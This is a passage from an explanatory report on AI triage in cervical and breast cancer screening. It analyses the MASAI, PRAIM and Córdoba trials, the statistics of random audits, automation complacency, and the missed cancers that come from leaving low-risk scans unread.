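A laboratory could use the same ranking to choose which negative slides to recheck, and the FocalPoint system selects at least 15% of them for rechecking. The highest fifth in the table made up 14.5% of all the slides and contained 64% of the treatable lesions. If the lesions that readers miss were spread in the same way, that group would include more than four times as many missed lesions as a random sample of the same size. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the machine may also give a low rank to cells that people overlook.

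Kitchener and colleagues thought that the no-further-review option deserved further study, but they calculated that reading every slide would still be worthwhile if the health service was willing to pay £2,500 for each extra treatable lesion found. Researchers have since tested the same idea on mammograms. The option's error rate in Manchester would not hold everywhere. England now tests for HPV first, and screeners read slides only from women who test positive. If one woman in five tested positive and those women had all the lesions, lesions would be five times as common among the slides. If the machine ranked healthy and diseased slides as before, the share of unread slides with a lesion would then rise from 0.2% to just over 1%.

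### Digital cytology today

Newer systems scan slides into digital images and use AI to find suspicious cells, which a person then examines on a screen. The British Association for Cytopathology's *New study highlights the potential of AI-assisted digital cytology* reports an estimate, from a 2026 model of the English programme, that this would cut staff time for reading and reporting slides by almost 70%, with people still making the final decisions. The gap in Manchester between the timed readings and the daily records is a reason to expect a smaller saving. The IBMS, the British professional body for biomedical scientists, wants the health service to begin controlled use under independent evaluation, while the UK's National Screening Committee is still assessing the technology.

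Chinese hospitals have tested such systems on patients. *Artificial intelligence enables precision diagnosis of cervical cytology grades and cervical cancer* (2024) compared an AI system, cytopathologists, and cytopathologists with the AI's help. Of the samples that the AI alone called negative, 0.6% were abnormal, compared with 1.1% for the doctors alone and almost none for the two together. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a study of 0.7 million women, cytologists agreed with more than 99% of the AI's normal results. The study suggests that AI could spare cytologists from reading most normal slides. But agreement between a cytologist and an AI does not prove that a woman is healthy. Also, if the AI had called nine women in ten normal, a 1% disagreement rate would still mean that cytologists disputed the results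 of about 6,300 women.

### The mathematics of a random audit

MAVARIC could count the lesions in the no-further-review group because people read every slide. A laboratory that really leaves those slides unread needs a random audit, in which people review a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unchecked. If a share *p* of the pile is wrong and the auditor checks *n* cases, the chance that the sample contains no errors is

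*(1 − p)ⁿ*

At an error rate of 0.2%, close to the rate in Manchester, an auditor's sample of 300 would contain no errors 55% of the time (0.998³⁰⁰), even though 100,000 such cases would contain 200 errors.

A random sample with no errors makes a high error rate unlikely. If 1% of the pile were wrong, 300 random cases would all be correct only about 5% of the time, so 300 clean reviews give a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. For a sample of *n* cases, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 5% gives a bound of roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reviews. One error in 300 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, with a best estimate of 0.33%.

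The upper bound on the error rate depends on how many slides are rechecked and hardly at all on the total number, provided the total is much larger than the sample. Rechecking a fixed 10% is therefore a strange way to measure error rates. A laboratory with 1,000 negative slides would recheck 100, and one with 100,000 would recheck 10,000. If neither found any errors, their bounds would be 3% and 0.03%. At the Manchester reading speed, rechecking 3,000 slides would take about 270 hours. That is about a sixth of the nearly 1,600 hours of first readings that a laboratory handling 80,000 slides a year would save by leaving 22% unread.

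Auditors also miss errors. If they catch only a share *s* of the errors in the items they check, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *s*).

| Clean reviews | Chance that the sample contains no errors, if 0.2% of the pile is wrong | Upper bound if auditors catch every error | Upper bound if they catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 55% | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

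The problem was worse in Manchester than in the last column. Rapid reviewers caught none of the four severe lesions among the no-further-review slides, so an audit by rapid review could have found no errors at almost any sample size. To estimate *s*, an organisation can mix known errors into the sample, as at least two Welsh laboratories did with abnormal slides to test their rapid review. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to see as the real ones. Auditors also raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real finds in a pile with so few errors, so someone needs to confirm each flag before it counts towards the error rate.

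An audit can catch errors or estimate how many there are, but the best sample for one purpose is a bad sample for the other. Random rechecking is a very inefficient way to catch errors in a pile that has few, since 300 slides from the Manchester group would contain 0.7 treatable lesions on average. Rechecking the 829 non-routine slides in that group could have caught eight of its ten lesions. But an auditor who took those slides as typical would have put the error rate at nearly 1%, more than four times the true figure, and one who checked only routine slides would have put it at 0.05%. The American rule mixes random slides with slides from high-risk patients, so it has the same problem unless the laboratory records why it chose each slide. With that record, the laboratory can calculate the error rate for each kind of patient and weight the rates by each kind's share of the whole pile, which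 gives the correct 0.22% for the Manchester group.

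## Sweden's MASAI trial: one reader for most mammograms, two for the riskiest

In the Manchester cervical trial, the machine did best when it picked out slides that nobody would need to read. A large Swedish mammography trial used AI more cautiously. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the AI score determined whether a second did too. The trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites in south-west Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI.

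### How the score divided the readings

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In theory about a tenth of examinations should get each score, but only 7.2% scored 10.

| AI risk score | Share of examinations | Radiologists reading | Marks on suspicious areas |
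|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 92.1% | One | Only for scores of 8 and 9 |
| 10 | 7.2% | Two | Yes |
| No score | 0.7% | Two | No |

Most of the examinations without a score were ones on which the software had failed, and these went back to ordinary double reading.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, both in their worklist and beside the images. The marks stayed hidden until radiologists switched them on, which they were told to do at the end of the reading. The trial's designers wanted the score to influence readers. They hoped that readers would raise fewer false alarms if they knew that cancer was unlikely, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was likely.

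The AI could not recall women itself. A radiologist could pass the examination as normal, recall the woman, or refer the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

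### Results from 2023 to 2026

The first results appeared in August 2023 and covered 80,033 of the women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that radiologists with AI support made 44.3% fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading. The difference in cancers fell just short of statistical significance, so the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined. According to Healthcare in Europe, they counted readings but did not measure the time saved.

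In February 2025 Hernström and colleagues published the screening results for the whole trial, including a 29% rise in cancers detected (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers over two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The table combines the two papers with the raw counts in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

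| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 83 more recalls than the standard group but only seven more false alarms, because 76 more of the recalled women had cancer.

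The gap in detection widened as the trial went on. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives roughly 94 cancers detected in the AI group and 58 in the standard group among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the AI and perhaps came to trust it more. The numbers are small enough that chance could also explain the widening.

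### What non-inferiority establishes

Most trials test whether one method is better than another. Finding no difference in such a trial is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because a small trial will often miss a real difference. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers decide in advance on a margin, the largest loss in performance they would accept, and the new method passes only if the data rule out a loss that large.

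MASAI's margin was 20%, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, AI group to standard group, had to be below 1.20. AI-supported screening passed, with a ratio of 0.88 and a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

The true effect could still be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 62 fewer to about 32 more per 100,000 women screened. At the unfavourable end, the AI group would have had about 17 extra interval cancers and 48,000 fewer readings, or one extra cancer for every 2,900 readings saved. Deciding whether that would be acceptable requires a judgement about harm, as did setting the trauma limits and choosing 20%.

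The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer and others reported a 12% reduction. The two groups differed by 11 interval cancers, and chance would typically produce a difference of about 13 between groups of this size if the two methods were equally good. Gommers and colleagues wrote that the study was "not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

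AI-supported screening also passed only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21, and AI-supported screening would have failed the test despite having fewer interval cancers than double reading. By the same arithmetic, if the two methods were equal, a trial with this few interval cancers would have only about a 23% chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 470 interval cancers in each group, which at Swedish rates means more than half a million women.

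Anyone who wants to show that lighter checking of other AI outputs is safe faces the same problem. The trial's precision depends on how many errors get through, so a system with few errors needs a very large trial. If two outputs in every 1,000 had serious errors that reviewers missed, the trial would need nearly half a million outputs, and someone would have to find all those errors afterwards. Two successive cuts in review, each just inside a 20% margin, could also together raise the error rate by 44%, unless the second trial compared the new level of review with the original one.

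### Fewer readers and more help at the same time

MASAI changed two things at once. Most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and the readers had scores, marks and a recall instruction that the standard group's readers lacked. The trial compared both changes together with double reading, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

Removing a reader is very unlikely to explain the 76 extra cancers. If the increase is real, it probably came from the AI's help, which may have more than made up for some cancers missed without a second reading. If some were missed that way, two readers with AI support for every woman would find even more, but the reduction in reading work would be lost. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study of that arrangement, in which detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. They describe the increase as similar to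 MASAI's in the same age group, which suggests that the second readings MASAI dropped would have found few more cancers. But the Spanish comparison group came from earlier years, and recalls rose too.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review published in September 2026, describes two trials that changed one thing at a time, or came closer to doing so than MASAI. In the Korean AI-STREAM study, which used a single reader throughout, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was 4% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The review also pools these two trials with MASAI, but it includes a warning against using the result because the trials addressed different questions.

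Many of the women with cancer in the AI group had two readers, so it is also easy to overstate how much of the work a single reader did. Fiona Gilbert, a radiologist at the University of Cambridge, said of the interim results that one reader using AI was comparable to or better than two expert readers, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography*. But according to figures in The Hospitalist, 136 of the roughly 244 cancers in the AI group by the interim analysis had come from the 490 extra-high-risk examinations. The procedure gave all of those examinations two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study published in January 2026, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers.

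If that percentage held in MASAI, about 44 of the 338 cancers were in the 48,875 examinations that had one reader. In the English data on double reading, 8.9% of cancers were found only by the second reader. At that rate, second readers would have found roughly four more cancers in the MASAI examinations that had one reader, or about one per 11,000 readings, compared with one per 1,280 in England, where second readers looked at every examination. The true rate could be several times higher, because cancers with low AI scores may be subtle ones that a first reader often misses. Even then, the dropped readings would have had a much lower review value than the average second reading.

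Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told AuntMinnieEurope that the team is running the same AI on the standard group's examinations (Allegretto, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*). The researchers can then compare examinations with similar scores in the two groups. Examinations that scored 10 had two readers in both groups, so a difference there would reflect the AI's help. Below 10, both the number of readers and the AI's help differed, so either could explain a difference. To isolate the value of the second reader, researchers would need a trial in which every reader had AI support and a random half of the low-scoring examinations got a second reading.

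### Where the result may not hold

The trial covered one country, one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one screening round. The radiologists were also experienced, with 11 of the 16 reading more than 5,000 examinations a year. Less practiced radiologists might be worse at dismissing the AI's false alarms. There were many of these, since the AI gave its top score to 7.2% of examinations and radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women overall.

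American radiologists interviewed in Hall (2026), *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, raised a more basic difficulty. Single reading is already the norm in the United States, so there is no second reading to save. In response to the concern that the trial took place in only one country, one of them, Wendie Berg, said that researchers have validated the software widely in diverse populations. That is reassuring about the scores, but it does not show that radiologists elsewhere would respond to them the same way.

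A programme that adopts the method now may also use newer software. The retrospective comparison of Transpara versions found that the newer one assigned the score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older one. The share of interval cancers that scored 10 stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would therefore have examined the mammograms of more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer, although many of those cancers were probably not visible at the time.

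### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, which exposes her to unnecessary treatment. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening at Queen Mary University of London, raised this concern about the interim results in 2023 because the AI group had more ductal carcinoma in situ. He said the concern would lessen if the grades and biological types of cancer were similar in the two groups. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* made a similar objection, noting that the AI group had nearly twice as many in situ cancers.

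The full results partly answer this question. In situ cancers rose from 45 to 68, a smaller rise than the interim figures had suggested, and each group had only three low-grade cases of ductal carcinoma in situ. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (July 2026), an expert panel argued that the extra cancers suggested real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since a harmless cancer would often fit the same description.

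Adding the interval cancers to those found at screening gives a better test. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so if AI only brought diagnoses forward, extra cancers at screening should be followed by fewer later. The table separates luminal A cancers, the invasive subtype with the best outlook, from the more dangerous subtypes.

| Type of cancer | At screening, AI v standard | Interval, AI v standard | Total, AI v standard |
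|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous invasive subtypes | 98 v 77 | 43 v 59 | 141 v 136 |
| Luminal A and unclassified invasive | 172 v 140 | 32 v 30 | 204 v 170 |
| In situ | 68 v 45 | 7 v 4 | 75 v 49 |
| All | 338 v 262 | 82 v 93 | 420 v 355 |

For the more dangerous subtypes, the two groups had nearly equal totals, but screening found more of the AI group's cancers. Earlier detection would produce this pattern, though the numbers are small. The other two rows contain 60 of the 65 additional cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers in those rows did not fall. The extra cancers may be slow-growing and would have caused symptoms after more than two years, or they may be overdiagnosed.

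The rise in sensitivity does not show whether the extra cancers found were harmful, because finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the standard group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Lång's team plans to study the next screening round. If AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer new cancers in that round than the standard group. This comparison works best if the standard group again has double reading without AI. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun using AI. If both groups have AI-supported screening next time, the standard group's total number of detected cancers could rise to match the AI group's, whether the extra cancers are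 dangerous or harmless.

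## Germany's PRAIM study: labelling easy scans and questioning a reader's "normal"

Whereas MASAI changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, PRAIM, a larger German study from the same years, kept two readers for every mammogram and used AI to influence how they read it. The software, from the Berlin company Vara, had two features. If an examination's risk score was below a low threshold, the radiologist's worklist showed a "normal" label beside it before anyone opened the images. If the score was above a high threshold and the radiologist called the examination normal, the software showed an alert, which Vara calls the safety net. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to keep or change the decision. The thresholds were set to label about 60% of examinations normal and make about 1.5% eligible for an alert, leaving the rest with neither.

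The label can save time because the reader sees it before reading the scan, but it also creates an expectation. The alert appears only after the reader has formed an opinion.

### The simulation behind the design

Both features come from an approach called decision referral, in which an AI system decides the cases it is confident about and refers the others to a person. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated it on old mammograms from the German programme. Vara funded the study and employed several of the researchers. The simulation used the AI's verdict when its score was very low or very high. For scores in between, it used the decision of one of the original radiologists.

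The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had supplied no training data. The researchers had used other mammograms to set the two thresholds, choosing what share of cancers could fall below the lower threshold and what share of healthy examinations could fall above the upper one.

| | Cancers allowed below the lower threshold | Healthy examinations allowed above the upper threshold | Correctly labelled normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
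|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | – | – | – | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | – | – | – | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Combination | 1% | 1% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| Combination | 3% | 1% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Combination | 5% | 1% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Combination | 3% | 2% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than one radiologist, but it improved on the radiologist's results when it decided only the cases with extreme scores. Labelling more examinations normal raised specificity, because radiologists cannot raise false alarms on mammograms they do not read, but it lowered sensitivity. When the AI labelled 73.8% of examinations normal, the combination found slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist alone.

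These figures include only cancers that the screening programme had found, so a sensitivity of 100% means detecting every cancer that the two original readers found together. Even the last combination in the table, one radiologist with the AI, missed about a tenth of those cancers. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every label and alert, whereas in PRAIM they could reject either.

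### Results, and a problem with the comparison

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Three of the 14 authors were affiliated with Vara. Two radiologists from a group of 119 read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman.

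For every examination, each radiologist chose between Vara's viewer and ordinary software without AI, so women were not assigned to groups at random. The AI group consists of the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used Vara's viewer. For 152,970 of them, only one radiologist used it. The control group consists of the 201,079 women for whom neither radiologist used it.

After statistical correction, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The one extra cancer per 1,000 women consisted of about 0.6 ductal carcinomas in situ and 0.4 invasive cancers, and the increase in invasive cancers could also be due to chance. The concern about overdiagnosis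 is therefore at least as strong as in MASAI.

The correction was necessary because radiologists could see the "normal" label before they chose their software. Some read all the labelled examinations in Vara's viewer, one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because consensus conferences were easier if everyone had made their notes in the same program. This switching put too many easy examinations in the AI group, where 59.4% had the label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers learned of the habit from users during the study and had to replace their planned analysis.

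Their new method, overlap weighting, starts by estimating the chance that an examination would end up in the AI group, based on its two readers and whether it had the label. Each examination is then weighted by its estimated chance of being in the other group. Suppose one pair of readers used the viewer for 90 of 100 labelled examinations. Each of the 90 gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so both groups add up to 9. If the pair had used the viewer for 50, both groups would add up to 25. The method balances the groups and gives the most weight to readers who used both programs often.

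The correction changed the results substantially. In the table, the middle row of each pair of measures is a simple recalculation from the study's counts. It gives both groups the same share of labelled examinations but does not adjust for who read them.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers per 1,000, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, corrected for the label only | 6.9 | 5.6 |
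| Cancers per 1,000, corrected for label and readers | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected for the label only | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, corrected for label and readers | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The increase in cancers detected appears in every version of the analysis. The finding that recalls did not rise depends entirely on the correction for readers, which assumes that radiologists who recall many women also used the AI viewer more. That is plausible, since recall rates vary widely between radiologists, and the result was similar when the researchers corrected for individual readers instead of pairs. They also ran a placebo analysis in which the AI could have had no effect. The difference in cancer detection was 0.8%, close to the expected zero, although the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. Correcting for readers cannot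 remove differences that the researchers did not record, such as why a reader switched software for a particular mammogram.

### Cancers per alert and cancers per easy case

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert. Readers had often flagged these on their own, so the software showed the alert for only 2,233. Readers changed their decision in 1,077 of those cases.

| | Alert shown | Labelled normal |
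|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 2,233 | 154,891 |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |
| Examinations per cancer | 11 | 7,745 |
| False alarms per cancer | 1.7 | 94 |

Readers spent an average of 39 seconds on a labelled examination and 67 seconds on any other. At 39 seconds each, reading all the labelled examinations once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. For examinations with an alert, the researchers give only the median time, 99 seconds, which would mean 18 minutes per cancer. The mean was probably higher, but even at three times the median, the time per cancer would be under an hour.

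Reading the labelled examinations also led to 1,885 false alarms. If each recall takes an hour of radiologist time, as the Norwegian workload estimate assumed, assessing the recalled women would take longer than reading all the labelled examinations once. Reviewing cases that look easy can therefore create work beyond the reading itself and worry healthy women.

An alert prompts a second look at a mammogram that a radiologist has already passed, so it is natural to compare alerts with ordinary second readers. In the English data on double reading, second readers looked at about 1,280 mammograms for each cancer they added, compared with 11 second looks for each cancer added through alerts. Both added almost exactly 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened, and about 30% of the added cancers were in situ in each case. Even on an optimistic estimate, the older computer-aided detection software made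 thousands of false marks for each cancer it added.

Some of the 204 cancers credited to the alerts might have been found without them. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them all, but each alert responded to only one reader's "normal", and in some cases the other reader may have been suspicious anyway. The alerts also cannot explain all the extra in situ cancers. They led to 61, or 0.23 per 1,000 women, while the corrected comparison shows an increase of 0.6 per 1,000. Readers may have looked harder at examinations without a label because they could infer that the AI had not judged them clearly normal, or the correction may have left some difference between the groups.

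Readers rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than half. Nobody has reported how many of those women later had cancer. If many did, the main problem with the alert would be that readers dismissed it too readily, and a third opinion on rejected alerts might be a good use of review time.

### Did the label make readers less careful?

If a "normal" label makes radiologists less careful, they should find fewer of the cancers that the AI has wrongly labelled normal. The software also scored the control group's examinations, but the readers in that group did not use the viewer that displayed the alerts, so the two groups can be compared. Eisemann and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it can be calculated from their counts.

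| Examinations that the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |

At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found 36 cancers instead of 20. This gap is consistent with automation complacency, but it is weak evidence for it. With only 45 cancers in total, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty. The readers also chose which program to use for each examination. If a radiologist opened a labelled examination in Vara's viewer, noticed something suspicious and switched to the usual software to prepare for the consensus conference, a cancer could move from the AI group to the control group without anyone having been careless.

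The recall rates do not fit simple complacency either, because inattentive readers should recall fewer women, and readers in the AI group recalled slightly more. But when recalls that followed an alert are excluded, their recall rate was 24% higher than the control group's for unlabelled examinations and only 13% higher for labelled ones, so the label may have made them slightly less likely to recall a woman. Eisemann and colleagues saw this as a possible benefit, since a reader who trusts the label will raise fewer false alarms. The same trust would also make a reader more likely to miss a cancer in an examination the AI has wrongly labelled normal.

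Experiments can separate these effects because the researchers control what each reader sees. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists found fewer cancers when an AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was normal. The MASAI team's planned comparison of examinations with similar scores may help less, because the trial's two groups also differed in how many people read the low-risk examinations.

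Even if complacency explains the whole gap in PRAIM, it led readers to miss about 16 cancers, while the alerts helped them find up to 204 more. A programme could keep the alerts and hide the labels, which would remove the risk of complacency but might lose some of the time saved. PRAIM cannot show how much time the labels saved, because the researchers could not time readings in the control group. Labelled examinations may have been quick because of the label or because they were easy.

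### If nobody read the labelled examinations

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a programme in which labelled examinations go straight to a normal result. They took the AI group's results and removed every recall and cancer that came from a labelled examination. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% before the removal, and recalls were 15.0% lower. The number of readings fell by 56.7%, but reading time would fall by only about 43%, based on the study's average times, because labelled examinations are quick to read.

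In the model, radiologists read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did in the study. But cancers would be more than twice as common among those mammograms, at about 16 per 1,000 instead of 6, which could change how radiologists read them. The estimated loss also depends on how well readers checked the labelled examinations. If complacent readers overlooked cancers there, the true loss from leaving those examinations unread is closer to the control group's 2.3 per 10,000 than to 1.3. Neither figure includes cancers that the AI and both readers all missed.

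Some missed cancers would later show up as interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine these, along with the rejected alerts, after two to three years. The University of Lübeck's project listing says PRAIM ended in April 2025, and the last women in the study passed the three-year mark in February 2026, but no interval-cancer results had appeared by early December 2026. MASAI has published its interval-cancer results, so for now it provides much better evidence about what AI-supported reading misses.

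Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, have moved beyond modelling and tried leaving some real screening mammograms unread by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without any radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different use, since radiologists there still read every examination. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately.

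Vara attributes the certification largely to a system that tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rate, and returns the site to full reading if these move outside set limits. This could catch a sudden fault, but detection rates are a poor way to spot cancers missed in unread mammograms. Suppose new equipment made the AI label ten times as many cancers normal as readers found among labelled examinations in PRAIM. A site with 18,500 women, about the median for the AI group, would miss around 14 of its roughly 119 cancers, but chance alone typically shifts a count of that size by about 11. A random audit would measure missed cancers directly. However, showing with 95% confidence that the unread mammograms contain fewer cancers than the control group's 2.3 per 10,000 would require reading nearly 13,000 of them without finding a cancer, which would take about 140 hours at the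 pace of PRAIM's readers.

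## Leaving low-risk scans unread: mammograms in Córdoba and California, and chest X-rays

Under rule-out, the policy that saves the most review time, a programme declares a case normal based on the AI's output, without a human reading it. The main risk is that some ruled-out cases contain a problem, and the false omission rate is the share that do. PRAIM's researchers could only model this policy, but a Spanish team ran it alongside ordinary double reading on the same women.

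### The Córdoba trial

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the AITIC trial in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. It covered 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended screening in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the researchers applied two strategies to every examination. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara, the software that MASAI used, first scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 were treated as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with AI support.

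Every woman in the trial had a human reading under the standard strategy, so the researchers could see which cancers the AI strategy alone would have missed.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
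| Women with a false alarm | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in recall ran from 9.0% to 20.6%, entirely above the 5% non-inferiority margin the researchers had set, so recall clearly got worse. AuntMinnie mistakenly reported that recall achieved non-inferiority. The trial's abstract, reproduced in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), states the opposite.

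The AI strategy would recall about 220 more women. At the Norwegian allowances of a minute per reading and an hour per recall, it would save about 660 hours of reading but add about 220 hours of assessment.

The 19,917 examinations that the AI strategy left unread contained 11 cancers that the standard readers found. That is 5.5 per 10,000 examinations or, with two readings each, one per 3,600 readings, about a third of the yield of second readings in England. These cancers were also hard to see. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports that 91% of them, which must mean 10 of the 11, had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A programme with a single reader would have found about six.

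These 11 cancers are among 24 that the standard readers caught and the AI strategy missed. The other 13 were in examinations that radiologists read with AI support and did not recall. ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 with the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found, but the right comparison between the two strategies is 24 with 54.

The 11 cancers do show the narrower effect of leaving examinations unread. All of the gain in detection came from the examinations that radiologists still read, where they found 228 cancers with AI support and 187 without it. If the programme had given readers that support and kept ordinary double reading for the low-scoring examinations, it would have found 239 cancers. Rule-out therefore missed 11 of those 239 cancers and saved 39,834 readings. The saving may justify the missed cancers, but the 15.2% increase in detection is not evidence that it does.

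The extra cancers also differed somewhat from those screening usually finds. The AI strategy found 35% more in situ cancers but only 10.1% more invasive ones, and more of its invasive cancers were grade I. This raises the same worry about overdiagnosis as in MASAI.

Nine of the 11 cancers in the unread group were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. By the trial's percentages, the AI ruled out about 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,800 ordinary mammograms, so the known misses were about 10 per 10,000 tomosynthesis examinations and 2 per 10,000 ordinary mammograms. The AI may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or human readers may see more on it, in which case the ordinary mammograms may contain similar cancers that nobody has found yet.

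### Gross, net and adjusted misses in California

To choose a threshold for rule-out, a screening programme needs to know how many of the cancers it now catches it would miss. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, worked this out for 114,229 mammograms taken at one Californian centre between 2006 and 2023. Radiologists had read all of them at the time, and 864 of the women had a cancer diagnosis within a year. The researchers ran Mirai, an open-source AI model, on the images and calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the ones that scored below a given threshold.

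They count the misses in three ways.

- The **gross** false omission rate counts every cancer in the unread pile.
- The **net** rate counts only those that the radiologists had caught, since the others would have gone undetected anyway.
- The **adjusted** rate also gives credit for cancers that radiologists used to miss among the examinations they still read, and might now catch:

*adjusted rate = (caught cancers now unread − g × missed cancers still read) ÷ unread examinations*

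Here *g* is the share of previously missed cancers that radiologists would now catch. The researchers mostly use 30%.

| | Looser threshold (0.20) | Stricter threshold (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations unread | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.17% | 0.07% |
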